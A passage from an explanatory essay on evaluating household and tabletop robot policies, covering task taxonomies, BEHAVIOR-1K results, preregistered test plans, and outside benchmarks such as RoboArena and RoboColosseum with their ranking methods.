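A taxonomy of possible changes helps a laboratory notice what its frame leaves out. In *A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies*, Gao, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) start from a basic task, such as "put carrot on plate", and classify changes to it by whether they affect one or more of the images, the instruction and the movements required. Changing the plate's colour affects only the images, and rewording the task as "put the orange object on the plate" affects only the instruction. Using a heavier carrot that looks the same affects only the movements, while replacing the carrot with a courgette affects all three. The taxonomy divides these categories into 22 narrower kinds of change, including table height, clutter and typing errors.

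The team used the taxonomy in more than 1,600 physical trials. In its tests of open-source policies, those that did well under one visual change tended to do well under others, with an average correlation of 0.84. For changes to the instruction, the correlation was −0.07. The team compared only a few policies, but if this pattern holds, a laboratory can test fewer visual changes. It can't assume that a robot that copes with typing errors will also understand "the big plate".

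Gao, Belkhale and colleagues advise researchers to give less attention to purely visual changes, apart from camera viewpoint, because policies already handle them better. This agrees with other benchmarks reviewed in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*. For changes to the instruction, their advice depends on the deployment. They matter a lot if owners talk to the robot freely, and much less if another program sends it a fixed set of commands. A taxonomy can't settle how often each change occurs, so the laboratory needs data from the places where the robot will work. For the table-clearing robot, it could proceed as follows:

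1. Decide which homes, tables and people the claim covers.
2. Ask a random sample of such households to keep a diary of their dinners for two weeks, recording what they did to clear the table and how long it took.
3. Collect photographs of the tables, and the exact words people would use to ask for help.
4. Compare this material with the taxonomy and look for gaps, such as candlelight or a camera that has slipped.
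5. Set aside some homes, objects and tasks that developers never see, and draw the test cases at random from those and from the rest.
6. Publish the frame, the weights, and the success rate for each stratum.

A diary is better than asking people which chores they would like a robot to do, because they may name the chores they most dislike rather than the ones they do most often. The sample will still be imperfect, since tidy families are probably more willing to photograph their tables. If the laboratory knows what share of households have small children, for example, it can partly correct for this by reweighting the diaries to match. Letting outside evaluators choose the tasks, as the RoboArena and RoboColosseum benchmarks do, brings in situations the developers wouldn't have thought of, but those evaluators are not a random sample of customers. Publishing the task list before the trials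 makes it harder to drop difficult tasks later.

Testing on new cases of the same tasks can reveal differences between policies that look equal. At the RoboEval Challenge in November 2026, the three leading entries were almost tied on the 50 official starting arrangements per task, which entrants could see. The organisers then ran all three on 1,000 unpublished arrangements per task. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (Larchenko, 2026), written by the winner, reports that the third-placed entry's score dropped from 0.987 to 0.978, while the winner's stayed about the same. All three still succeeded in about 99% of trials, so these tasks may now be too easy to give buyers much useful information.

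### One hundred chores in BEHAVIOR-1K

BEHAVIOR-1K is much broader, with 1,000 simulated household activities. The BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026) used 100 of them, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven simulated homes. A two-armed robot on wheels has to find the objects, often in several rooms, and meet every goal condition. The time limit is 1.5 times the average time human operators needed. Entries also receive a progress score, called the Q-score, based on the share of conditions they meet.

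The best entry in the 2025 BEHAVIOR Challenge completed 12.4% of its held-out trials, according to the *Challenge Leaderboard*. Stanford's AI Index quoted this figure, and Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, contrasted it with 89.4% on RLBench, a simulated benchmark with simpler tasks. Ticong's April headline was out of date within seven months. He, Ye and colleagues (2026) report in *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* that the runner-up in the 2026 contest completed 41.2% of 2,000 trials on hidden arrangements.

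The 2025 and 2026 contests aren't directly comparable, since the 2026 contest had twice as many tasks and a shorter time limit. Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues won in 2025 and came ninth in 2026, and their paper *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (2026) allows a closer comparison. On the 50 tasks that appeared in both years, the Q-score of their learned policy rose from 0.260 to 0.371. Its score over all 100 tasks in 2026 was 0.392, so the new tasks must have been slightly easier for it on average.

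The contest gives all 100 tasks equal weight, but households need some tasks done more often than others. Larchenko and colleagues' policy scored at least 0.75 on 13 tasks and zero on 8. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) succeeded at cooking a brisket in 7 of 10 trials, boxing up food after dinner in 5, tidying a bathroom in 2 and cleaning a patio in none. A family that boxes up food every day and has the bathroom tidied once a week would see a success rate of about 46%, and a family with the opposite habits would see about 24%. These figures are rough because ten trials per task leave each rate very uncertain. The Q-score was 0.70 for both boxing up food and tidying the bathroom, so it would not have shown this difference.

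A good result on 100 tasks also doesn't show that a robot can do tasks outside that set. Every task in the contest comes with 200 training demonstrations, and only the arrangements in the test are new. Larchenko and colleagues' learned policy takes a learned code for each of the 100 tasks instead of an instruction, so it can't be asked to do anything else. For 14 tasks that the policy found hard, the team used GPT-6 Astra instead, which raised the average Q-score on them from 0.108 to 0.639. But Astra had practised each task beforehand, with access to the human demonstrations. This is legitimate in a contest with a published task list, but a company that calls its robot general-purpose would also need to test it on tasks for which it has had no demonstrations or practice.

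### If nobody knows the mix

The maker may not know the deployment distribution before the robot goes on sale. But any average uses some set of weights, and if the maker doesn't choose them deliberately, they will reflect whatever the laboratory found convenient to test. Publishing the success rate for each stratum lets buyers apply their own weights. A buyer who thinks 20% to 60% of their tables are hard can work out that the robot from the opening example would succeed 62% to 84% of the time. If the robot is worth buying at both ends of that range, the buyer doesn't need a better estimate. Otherwise, the buyer could count hard tables for two weeks before deciding.

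General-purpose robots are a harder case because they may have no single deployment distribution. Owners will think of jobs that no diary recorded and stop requesting the ones the robot keeps failing, so the mix of jobs depends partly on the robot. A maker can still state an operating domain, as developers of driverless cars do, and limit its claim to that domain. For our robot, the domain might be indoor tables of normal height, with unbroken dishes and no lit candles. Several narrow claims, each with its own distribution, would be more useful than one rate for "household tasks".

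However, a maker can raise its success rate by shrinking the domain. If our robot's domain includes only easy tables, the maker can advertise a 95% success rate. But in a home where 40% of tables are easy, a robot that attempts only those would clear 38% of all tables, compared with 62% if it attempted every one. The maker should therefore publish the share of ordinary requests that fall inside the domain. It should also publish what the robot does with the others, because declining to touch a table with lit candles is better than trying and failing.

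Averages can also hide groups of people for whom the robot hardly works. When Gao, Belkhale and colleagues translated instructions into another language, two of three policies on a two-armed robot failed almost completely, while the third still worked. If 3% of customers speak that language at home, even total failure for them lowers the average success rate by at most three percentage points. Makers should therefore report success rates for such groups separately, however small they are.

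Success rates can hide problems within a stratum too. In one trial that Higham and colleagues describe, π0.5 dropped a bowl after a change of camera angle, then picked it up and put it on the plate. The benchmark counted this as a success, but it probably wouldn't have been one with a china bowl. Higham and colleagues also found that policies with similar success rates under the same change could differ substantially in how smoothly and efficiently they moved.

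Reporting by stratum takes many trials. Ten strata with 20 trials each need 200 trials, and each success rate is still a very rough estimate. If the robot's true success rate is 80% in every stratum, the lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 66% by chance. A laboratory that finds a low rate for wine glasses, for example, should run new trials with them before concluding that the robot can't handle them.

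## Does fixing the test plan in advance help?

Reporting a success rate for every stratum helps buyers, but it also gives the maker more numbers to choose from. The robot whose lowest measured rate among ten strata averaged 66% by chance would have a highest rate averaging about 93%, and an advertisement could quote only that figure. Preregistration makes such choices harder to hide, because researchers publish a dated plan before running any trials, and readers can compare it with the final report.

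### What each part of the plan blocks

| What the plan fixes | What researchers can no longer do unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Test several checkpoints and report the best |
| Task draw | Choose easy tasks, or drop hard ones after seeing the results |
| Primary outcome | Record success, progress and speed, then headline whichever looks best |
| Number of trials and stopping rule | Stop during a lucky streak, or add trials until a difference becomes significant |
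| Exclusion rule | Blame failed trials on the hardware and leave them out |
| Analysis | Try several tests or weightings and report the most favourable |

The primary outcome is the one measure that researchers choose in advance to decide the question. In *PhAIL*, three different policies came first depending on how the company summarised the same data, so a developer who chose the summary afterwards could have declared any of the three the winner.

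An exclusion rule has to be specific enough to settle disputes about which trials count. *Rho* (2026), which presents a VLA, has a usable rule. If the policy's behaviour interrupts a trial, the trial is a failure. If an unrelated camera, communication or hardware fault stops it before the policy has done anything meaningful, the operator resets the scene and repeats the trial. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), by contrast, set no standard time limits for its 2,518 trials of seven policies on low-cost arms, so the operators decided when a trial had gone on long enough. Operators who wait longer will probably record more successes.

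Researchers can still depart from a registered plan, sometimes for good reasons, as long as they say so. A company can also preregister an easy test, such as one with nearly empty tables, and a lenient definition of success. The plan is then public, but somebody still has to read it to notice how easy the test was.

### Hidden tests and registered reports

A hidden test set prevents developers from tuning a policy to the test cases, but it doesn't stop them from submitting 20 checkpoints and reporting the best, or from choosing a flattering measure. Preregistration can limit this selective reporting, but if the plan lists the tasks publicly, developers can practise them.

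Preregistration and sealed test data work well together. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models that learn how fluids move, kept its final test data sealed. For two of its three experiments, the software would open the data only if the preregistration was already in the project's version history and nobody had changed it. A fixed script then opened each set once.

Benchmarks also fix part of the plan. *RoboDojo* (2026) collects the layouts for its physical trials in advance, ends each trial at a step limit, and has three people score every video independently. But developers still decide which checkpoint to enter and when.

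In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish the study before the researchers collect any data. *Practical routes to preregistration*, a guide for neuropsychologists, explains that a journal that accepts the plan must publish the paper whatever the results, if the researchers follow the agreed methods and discuss the results appropriately. The journal *Cortex* launched the format in 2013, and more than 300 journals now offer it. Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot (2019), in *Registered reports*, trace the idea to the mid-1970s, when the parapsychologist Martin Johnson tried it in the *European Journal of Parapsychology*.

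The journal's promise addresses publication bias, which a plan alone can't prevent. If journals prefer papers in which the new policy wins, the published record will make new policies look better than they are, even if every laboratory follows its plan.

### Evidence from medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. The treatment showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome in 17 of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%), but in only 2 of the 25 published later (8%). Researchers had entered outcomes in the public registry ClinicalTrials.gov before publication for all of the later trials and none of the earlier ones.

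Twelve of the 25 later trials showed a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If the researchers had been free to pick their primary outcome after seeing the results, they could have reported a benefit in between 12 and 14 of these trials (48% to 56%), close to the share before 2000.

Even so, a before-and-after comparison can't show that registration caused the fall, as Kaplan and Irvin acknowledge. The registered trials all came after the unregistered ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also be responsible. Ordinary care for heart patients was improving, which left less room for new treatments to help. The institute had also become directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Kaplan and Irvin could rule out some other explanations. For example, the later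 trials did not face tougher comparisons, since the share that used a placebo barely changed (60% before and 64% after).

The study also checked only whether researchers registered a trial before publishing it, a weaker standard than registering it before it began. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, so some may have been well under way when researchers registered them.

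Registration doesn't ensure that researchers follow their plans either. In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared each paper with the outcomes its researchers had specified before the trial. The papers correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also included 365 new outcomes without declaring them as new. Replacing or adding outcomes without saying so is called outcome switching. The team accepted any change that a paper declared, and still found discrepancies in 58 of the 67 trials.

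Some of the switching was probably careless. An earlier review that the team cites found eight studies of whether switching helped the results. In those studies, switching favoured significant outcomes in half the trials. But outsiders could not have detected the switching without the registry entries and protocols.

In psychology, the largest difference appears with registered reports. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 of them with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. Researchers chose their own format, so part of the gap may exist because they use registered reports for claims they already doubt.

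Preregistration seems to affect results much less when the journal hasn't promised to publish them. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023), in *Preregistration in practice*, matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 others on similar topics from the same year. On average, 69% of the results in the preregistered studies were positive, compared with 68% in the others. The team counted nearly all the results in the unregistered papers, including minor ones, which could have hidden a difference in the main findings. But much of the 52-point gap in Scheel and colleagues' comparison may also come from the decision to publish rather than the plan.

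The preregistered studies did have larger samples, with a median of 216 participants compared with 116. Their researchers were also more likely to calculate in advance how many participants they needed (55% compared with 23%). Careful researchers may be more willing to preregister, so preregistration may not have caused these differences. These results are still the most encouraging for robotics, because robotics laboratories usually run too few trials, and preregistering would require researchers to state and justify the number.

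### Preregistration in robotics

Four searches of the main online archive of robotics papers found no preregistered physical evaluation of a robot policy. They may have missed some, but the practice is clearly rare.

Preregistration is a little more common in research on human-robot interaction. *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction* (Spitale, Stower and colleagues, 2023) found that 10 of 296 papers from 2020 to 2022 (3.4%) reported one. These studies mostly concern how children respond to a robot, and people often control the robot, so even these ten are not evidence about policies. Spitale and colleagues point out that many conferences and journals in the field don't require preregistration.

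Several recent machine-learning papers have registered tests that need no physical trials. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) lists each registered test with its registration time and verdict. In one, a prediction about which settings would succeed more often scored 0.74, below the 0.8 the plan required, and the list records the overall test as a failure. Without the plan, readers might well have accepted 0.74 as good agreement.

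The most thorough example that uses robot data is *Stand-In Effects and Pooling Amplification* (Xu, Chen and Li, 2026). They tested whether a statistical method, working with a model that predicts video, could detect that a robot's commands affect what happens next. Before the test, they registered their protocol and analysis code on the Open Science Framework, a public registry. They identified the files by their hashes, which are short fingerprints calculated from each file that change if even one character of the file changes.

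Their random numbers came from a public randomness beacon, a service that publishes unpredictable values on a schedule. They used the first value due at least two minutes after registration, so they could not have known which recordings would be in the final test. The plan required the method to detect the effect in at least 120 of 159 recordings, and it did so in 155. Five of their six dated predictions came true.

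Xu, Chen and Li analysed existing recordings of a robot arm pushing objects instead of running new trials, and their result does not measure how often any policy succeeds at a task. The recordings had been public for years, so readers also have to trust the researchers' statement that they had not looked at the relevant images before. Physical trials avoid that problem if nobody can know the test cases until after registration.

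### A registration for the table-clearing robot

Suppose a company wants to claim that its robot clears tables in unfamiliar homes. Its registration could fit on one page:

| Item | Registered plan |
|---|---|
| Claim | The robot clears at least 70% of weekday dinner tables in homes it has never seen |
| Policy and robot | The checkpoint whose hash is attached, frozen on 11 January 2027; the two-armed model on sale; no updates during the study |
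| Homes | 600 volunteer households in three cities, none of which supplied training data; hash of the full list attached |
| Draw | Seed: the first beacon value after noon UTC on 12 January. The attached script puts the homes in random order and gives each one a weekday. The first 100 take part. If a household cancels before the robot arrives, the next on the list replaces it |
| Trial | One dinner per home; 15 minutes of set-up, no practice; 20 minutes to finish; no human help, on site or remote |
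| Primary outcome | Table empty, nothing broken, no food on the floor. Two people score the video separately. If they disagree or can't tell, the trial is a failure |
| Secondary outcomes | Share of items cleared, time taken, breakages |
| Stopping | After 100 trials. If the robot injures anyone, the study ends and the claim fails |
| Exclusions | None once the robot has received its instruction |
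| Analysis | Exact 95% confidence interval for the success rate. The claim passes if the lower end is above 70%, which takes at least 80 successes |
| Publication | Every outcome, with videos where households agree, by 30 April 2027, whatever the result |

The company freezes the policy and registers the list of homes before the beacon publishes the seed. If the seed came first, the company could train the policy for the 100 homes on the list.

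Letting the company choose its own seed would also be a mistake, even though the draw would still look random. Suppose the robot clears 95% of easy tables and 40% of hard ones, and half of the 600 homes have easy tables. A company that knew which homes these were could try 1,000 seeds in seconds and keep the best one. That draw would include about 65 easy homes and raise the expected success rate from 68% to about 76%. If the seed comes from the beacon instead, anyone who has the list can rerun the script and check the draw. The team could also show a fresh beacon value on camera at the start of each trial, to prove that the recording was made after that value was published.

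The exclusion rule is stricter than the one in *Rho*. Repeating a trial after a camera fault makes sense when comparing policies, because the policy didn't cause the fault. But if the claim is about how well the robot works in homes, the trial should count as a failure, because the table is still dirty.

A hundred trials are barely enough to test this claim. A robot with a true success rate of 70% would reach 80 successes less than 2% of the time. A robot with a true rate of 85% would pass 93% of the time, but one at 80% would pass only 56% of the time, so a company with an 80% robot should register more trials or a more modest claim. Abuelsamen also proposes at least 100 physical trials for measuring a success rate, with a criterion written before the run, although that protocol is still untried. Five robots, each working one dinner per evening, would finish the 100 trials in 20 weekdays.

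The result would apply only to homes like those on the list. Preregistration can't make volunteers typical, but buyers can see from the plan how the company recruited them.

### Exploration, secrecy, updates and checking

Spitale and colleagues report that some researchers resist preregistration because they fear unfair penalties for exploratory work. A roboticist investigating why a gripper drops spoons shouldn't need a registered plan. Preregistration only requires researchers to label such work as exploratory and to confirm what they find on new trials. Spitale and colleagues suggest registering after pilot studies, once the design is final. A company could therefore compare 20 checkpoints however it likes, pick one, and then register the plan for testing it.

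Xu, Chen and Li preregistered an analysis of a biology experiment, but it failed to detect a known effect of light on cells. They worked out why, changed the method, and registered the new version before obtaining data they had never looked at. The new version detected the effect.

Some evidence suggests that fixed plans don't make research dull. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers rated 29 registered reports and 57 ordinary papers on similar topics. They saw no difference in novelty or creativity, and rated the registered reports as more rigorous.

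A company can register a test plan without revealing its policy, which it may reasonably want to keep secret. The hash proves which checkpoint the company tested without revealing how it works, and hashing can also keep the households' addresses private. A company can also keep its software private and still have its results published. *RoboDojo*, for example, has a track for closed-source models and publishes videos and scores for entries on its official leaderboard.

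Companies may be more worried about failing in public. They could ask the registry to keep each plan sealed until they release the results, but then they could keep failed studies sealed forever. A robot with a true success rate of 75% has a 15% chance of succeeding in at least 80 of 100 trials. If its maker can register five such studies and reveal only the best, the chance that the revealed study reaches 80 is 55%. A fair compromise would be for the registry to publish the existence and date of each registration at once, and to unseal the plan on a fixed date even if no results have appeared.

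Fast model updates are a harder problem. Writing the plan needn't take long. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026), which reproduces a model that predicts a robot's movements, recorded some of its decision rules only 1 to 13 hours before the data that tested them. But a test of 100 dinners takes weeks, and by then the company may have replaced the checkpoint. The company could keep the same plan and draw new homes for each major version. For minor updates, it could keep advertising the old result if it names the version it tested. It would also have to publish the result for every version it tests under the plan, because otherwise it would be picking the best checkpoint again.

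Registration helps much less if nobody checks it. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to check each trial. They sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 misreported trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter they received, although both had endorsed the CONSORT reporting standard.

Robot researchers can make this check easier than it was for those trials. If the registration includes the analysis script and the company releases the outcome of every trial, a reader can run the script and compare its output with the reported results in minutes. Someone other than the researchers also needs to hold the record. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) saved its predictions in version control before each batch of simulated experiments, and reported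 that its main prediction failed completely. Reporting that failure is reassuring, but people can set the dates on their own version-control entries, so a company's private records would be weak proof of when it made its plan.

Buyers have the best reason to check results against a registered test plan, and some can insist on having one. A hotel group ordering fifty robots could require a publicly registered plan before the trials, spend a day comparing it with the results, and make part of the payment depend on the registered outcome.

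## What happens when outsiders run the tests?

A registered plan lets a hotel group check that a robot company ran the test it promised. But the company still lays the tables, runs the robot and decides what counts as broken. Outsiders can take over this work. They have less reason to favour the robot, and they haven't picked up the habits that help the company's staff prevent failures.

### Rerunning, rebuilding and testing in new places

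Suppose a company reports that its robot cleared the table in 43 of 50 trials in its test room. An outsider could take the same checkpoint to the same room and run another 50 trials. If the robot succeeds about as often, the company probably didn't miscount, score too generously or stop during a lucky streak. But these trials wouldn't show whether the robot works elsewhere, because a policy that works only under that room's lamp would also pass.

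To catch that problem, the outsider could rebuild the test elsewhere with another robot of the same model and copies of the table and plates. If the result is similar, it probably doesn't depend on some unrecorded detail of the original room. But the plates and their positions would still match the original, so the rebuilt test doesn't measure how the robot would perform in an unfamiliar kitchen.

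To find out whether a robot performs as well outside the company's test room, an outsider has to run trials in places that nobody has arranged to resemble that room. A lower success rate there wouldn't mean that the company had misreported its own.

### Hosted robots: RoboChallenge and RoboDojo

A platform can make reruns easy by keeping the same robots and props available to everyone. RoboChallenge, the fleet on which testers found "sweet spots", has four types of robot. Developers keep the policy on their own computer, which requests camera images and sends back movements for the robot to carry out in order. A company can therefore take part without revealing how its policy works.

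The platform's first benchmark, Table30, has 30 tasks on or around a table, such as turning on a light switch, watering a plant and making a vegetarian sandwich. Each policy gets ten trials per task. In the first results, from October 2025, the leader was a version of π0.5 that the organisers had trained separately for each task. Yakefu and colleagues report a success rate of 42.67% in their summary, but their task-by-task results average 43.7%, a difference of three trials in 300. The policy stacked bowls in all ten trials but failed every trial of seven other tasks, including watering the plant and making the sandwich.

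The first five entries succeeded in an average of 5% of trials on tasks where the same view can appear at different stages. Their policies acted on the current images alone, so they couldn't distinguish the trip to an object from the trip back.

*RoboDojo*, released in July 2026, includes 18 physical tasks on three models of two-armed robot. Its designers fix the positions of the arms, cameras and lights, and they publish the hardware design so that others can build the same station. π0.5 led the ten policies in the July results with a success rate of 12.8%, or 23 of 180 trials. Eleven of those successes came from stacking bowls and standing up bottles. Other tasks include plugging in a charger, hanging up mugs and taking LEGO apart. Expert teleoperators succeeded every time, so the arms can do all 18 tasks.

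On RoboChallenge, nobody can verify what is running on the developer's computer. Yakefu and colleagues acknowledge that a user could run a different model from the one named on the leaderboard, or use several specialised models when the rules call for a single general one. A person could also help control the robot. The organisers rely on users' honesty and encourage them to release their models.

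*RoboDojo* counts a result as verified only if the developer publishes the checkpoint, code and settings, and the organisers also test the policy on hidden layouts. Anyone who doubts the result can then rerun the published checkpoint.

### A second site for VLA-REPLICA

Few laboratories can afford to copy an expensive test station. *VLA-REPLICA* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a design that costs about $1,050. It has a small SO-101 arm, two cameras, a set of everyday objects and a photographer's light box to keep the lighting constant. Builders use an image overlay to line up the cameras. Each motor's zero position varies between cheap arms, so a calibration step converts the policy's movements into joint angles and then into commands for the new arm.

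To test the design, someone with no experience of the benchmark built a second station at another location. The team then ran the same four policies there on five tasks, with five trials per task:

| Policy | Original site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| ACT | 28% | 32% |
| SmolVLA | 40% | 44% |
| π0 | 56% | 48% |
| π0.5 | 72% | 68% |
| Average | 49% | 48% |

On three further tasks with unfamiliar colours or shapes, the average was 55% at the original site and 50% at the new one. The policies ranked in the same order at both sites on the five main tasks, which is encouraging.

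There were too few trials to show that the two sites agree closely. Over all eight tasks, the policies succeeded in 82 of 160 trials at the first site and 78 of 160 at the second. If the trials were independent, the true success rate at the second site could be from about 13 points lower to 8 points higher than at the first. For π0.5 alone on the five main tasks, the margin of error on the difference is about 25 points.

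Huang and colleagues chose the tasks with the highest success rates at the original site. This makes some sense, because a policy that always fails at a task can't do worse elsewhere. But with so few trials per task, some of the chosen tasks probably scored well partly through luck, so their success rates would probably fall slightly at the second site even if the two stations were identical. The benchmark's designers also ran the trials at both sites, so a laboratory with no stake in the benchmark would provide a more independent check.

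### RoboArena: blinded comparisons at seven universities

Keeping conditions the same when rebuilding a set-up takes a lot of effort. *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) lets the conditions vary instead. Seven universities used the same type of Franka arm, mounted on a movable table. An evaluator requests two policies from a central server, arranges whatever scene they like and writes an instruction. They run both policies from closely matched starting positions, without knowing the identity of either. They then give each a progress score from 0 to 100, record which they preferred and explain why.

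The universities don't need to agree on the tasks, because both policies in each comparison attempt the same task. The blinded Toyota experiment also compared policies on the same tasks, but within one organisation. RoboArena included 612 such comparisons of seven policies, in dozens of scenes.

In 11% of the comparisons, the evaluator's preference didn't match the progress scores. For example, two policies both finished a task, but one dropped the object too early and had to pick it up again. The evaluator gave them equal scores but preferred the other policy. Preferences can therefore reflect hesitation and clumsiness that a success rate doesn't measure, but they also depend on the evaluator's taste.

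### Turning preferences into a ranking

The standard method is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy an ability θ. The probability that an evaluator prefers policy A to policy B is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ_A − θ_B))

A computer finds the abilities that make the recorded preferences most likely. Suppose evaluators prefer A to B three times out of four, and B to C just as often. The odds are 3 to 1 in each case, so the model predicts odds of 9 to 1, or a 90% chance, that evaluators will prefer A to C, even if nobody has compared them directly.

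The model treats every comparison as if it took place under the same conditions, which isn't true when evaluators invent their own tasks. If a task is far too hard for both policies, the evaluator's preference is weak evidence of which is better. Atreya and colleagues extended the model by sorting comparisons into hidden task groups. Each group has its own difficulty, and a policy can be better or worse in one group than its overall ability suggests. With their default of 60 groups, the model has more than 500 adjustable parameters for only 612 comparisons, so it depends on penalties that keep many of the parameters small.

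To check the rankings, evaluators also ran the other five policies on each task, making 4,284 trials in all. The team then ranked all seven policies by their average progress over these trials, as a reference. The rankings from paired comparisons were closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks and 44 trials per policy. RoboArena had an advantage, because the reference used the same tasks as the paired comparisons and included their trials. Even so, the result is a reason to doubt that 44 trials on tasks chosen by a laboratory can rank policies meant for any task.

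The conventional test came from an earlier paper, led by Pertsch, on π0-FAST, one of the seven policies. This is a rare case where a maker's own test can be compared with a broader test of the same policy, and the maker's test ranked the policies less accurately.

Even a perfect ranking of policies doesn't show how often any of them succeed. Suppose evaluators always prefer the policy that completes the task, and we ignore ties. If one policy succeeds in 90% of trials and another in 75%, the better one wins three-quarters of the comparisons. It wins about the same share if the success rates are 10% and 3.6%, so the top-ranked robot could be one that a household would be glad to own or one that it would probably return.

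### RoboColosseum: 124 sites in 41 days

*RoboColosseum* (November 2026) is a much larger effort. Its organisers hired up to 30 full-time operators because tests that rely on students and volunteers are hard to sustain. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, they collected 5,699 comparisons at 124 sites. The sites include offices, parks, dormitories, food courts, homes and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China.

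These comparisons belong to the Open Track, in which systems get no training for the task. As in RoboArena, a local evaluator invents a task and compares two unnamed systems. Five of the eight systems were VLAs. The other three were the general-purpose models GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. These three received the camera images and called a software tool to move the robot, with at most 30 decisions per trial.

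The general-purpose models did surprisingly well against the VLAs. In 901 comparisons, the general-purpose model made more progress in 394 and the VLA in 265, with the rest tied. On average, Claude made 12.1 percentage points more progress than its VLA opponents and GPT-6 Astra made 11.0 points more, while Grok made 7.5 points less.

But all eight systems usually failed. The organisers divided the tasks into six categories, such as picking and placing, opening and closing, and handling cloth. No system succeeded in more than 13% of trials in any category. MolmoAct2 had the highest comparison score of the five VLAs in every category, with success rates between 6% and 13%. Evaluators also rated each task's difficulty from 1 to 10. The systems succeeded in 30.7% of trials on tasks rated 1 to 4 and in 0.4% on tasks rated 9 or 10.

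Neither the 13% nor a laboratory's 86% estimates the success rate in a typical household. Evaluators chose the tasks, and someone testing a robot may well ask for harder or stranger things than a family would. Evaluators could also choose harder tasks as policies improve, which would keep the comparisons informative but mean that success rates from different years describe different tasks. The evaluators' choice of tasks does less to explain the low success rate on easy ones, since a household that asked only for those would still have seen about two failures in every three attempts.

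The organisers base their main ranking on successes rather than preferences. They model the probability that a policy with ability θ succeeds at a task with difficulty β as

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The model's estimate of a task's difficulty rises if both policies fail and falls if both succeed. A simple record of wins and ties would count both outcomes as ties. Because each task appears in only one comparison, the evaluator's difficulty rating provides a starting estimate of β.

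To see whether the ranking depended on the sites, the team repeatedly split the sites in half and ranked the systems separately in each half. For the Franka arm and the two-armed YAM robot, the two rankings put about 85% of pairs of systems in the same order. For the small SO-101 arm, the figure was only 59%, where chance would give 50%. Anyone testing on that arm at just a few sites could easily have reached a different ranking.

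The team also measured how many comparisons are needed for a stable ranking. Random samples of about 1,100 comparisons agreed with the full ranking on 90% of pairs on average, and samples of about 4,800 agreed on 95%. When software chose the pairs whose order was most uncertain, 400 to 500 comparisons were enough for 90%. These figures measure agreement with the final ranking, which would reach 100% once the sample included every comparison, even if that ranking were wrong.

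### From 13% to 93.6% in the same study

*RoboColosseum* also has a Fine-tune Track, which tests VLAs after further training on a particular task. The organisers set five tasks for each of four robots and recorded 100 training demonstrations per task, using the same robot in the same place as in the later trials. They trained each policy on those demonstrations and ran 25 trials per task. The table shows the average success rates.

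| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101 (small arm) | 82.4% | 77.6% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka (research arm) | 42.4% | 84.0% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| YAM (two arms) | 20.0% | 93.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Unitree G1 (humanoid) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On the two-armed robot, π0.5 succeeded in 117 of 125 trials, including all 25 attempts to clear the canteen table. This is a good result, but it applies to five tasks in places where the policy had training demonstrations. In the Open Track of the same study, the model never exceeded 13% in any category. A company could still truthfully advertise "93.6% in independent tests", so it would help buyers to know whether the robot was trained where it was tested.

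The ranking of the policies changed greatly from one robot to the next. The organisers ranked them by average progress and measured agreement across the four robots with Kendall's W, which runs from 0 (no overall agreement) to 1 (identical rankings). W was 0.24, and four random rankings would average 0.25, so these results are no evidence that the best policy on one robot will be better than average on another. Some real agreement could have gone undetected, because there were only five policies and the tasks differed between robots.

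Policies that did well without task training did not reliably do well after it. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five VLAs in the Open Track and first in the Fine-tune Track. Only three of the ten pairs of policies kept the same order in both tracks. The tracks also used different tasks, places and starting checkpoints, any of which could explain the changes.

On the humanoid, every policy failed all 125 trials, but average progress ranged from 13.3% to 23.2%. In all five tasks, a policy could earn some progress just by walking forward. A buyer should probably treat all five policies as unable to do the job.

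Operators stopped two sets of trials on the two-armed robot because continuing was unsafe. They ended LingBot-VLA v2's drawer test after one trial and GR00T N1.7's microwave test after nine. The organisers scored all 25 trials in each set as failures with no progress, including those that nobody ran. If every missing trial had succeeded, LingBot's average for that robot would have been 49.6% instead of 30.4%, and GR00T's 32.8% instead of 20.0%.

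Counting these trials as failures makes sense for a buyer, since a robot that people have to stop can't finish the job. But both kinds of failure score zero, so the average doesn't distinguish a dangerous policy from one that gently misses the drawer. The organisers mark the two cases in their detailed results, but a separate count of safety stops for every policy would be better still.

### One model in several outside tests

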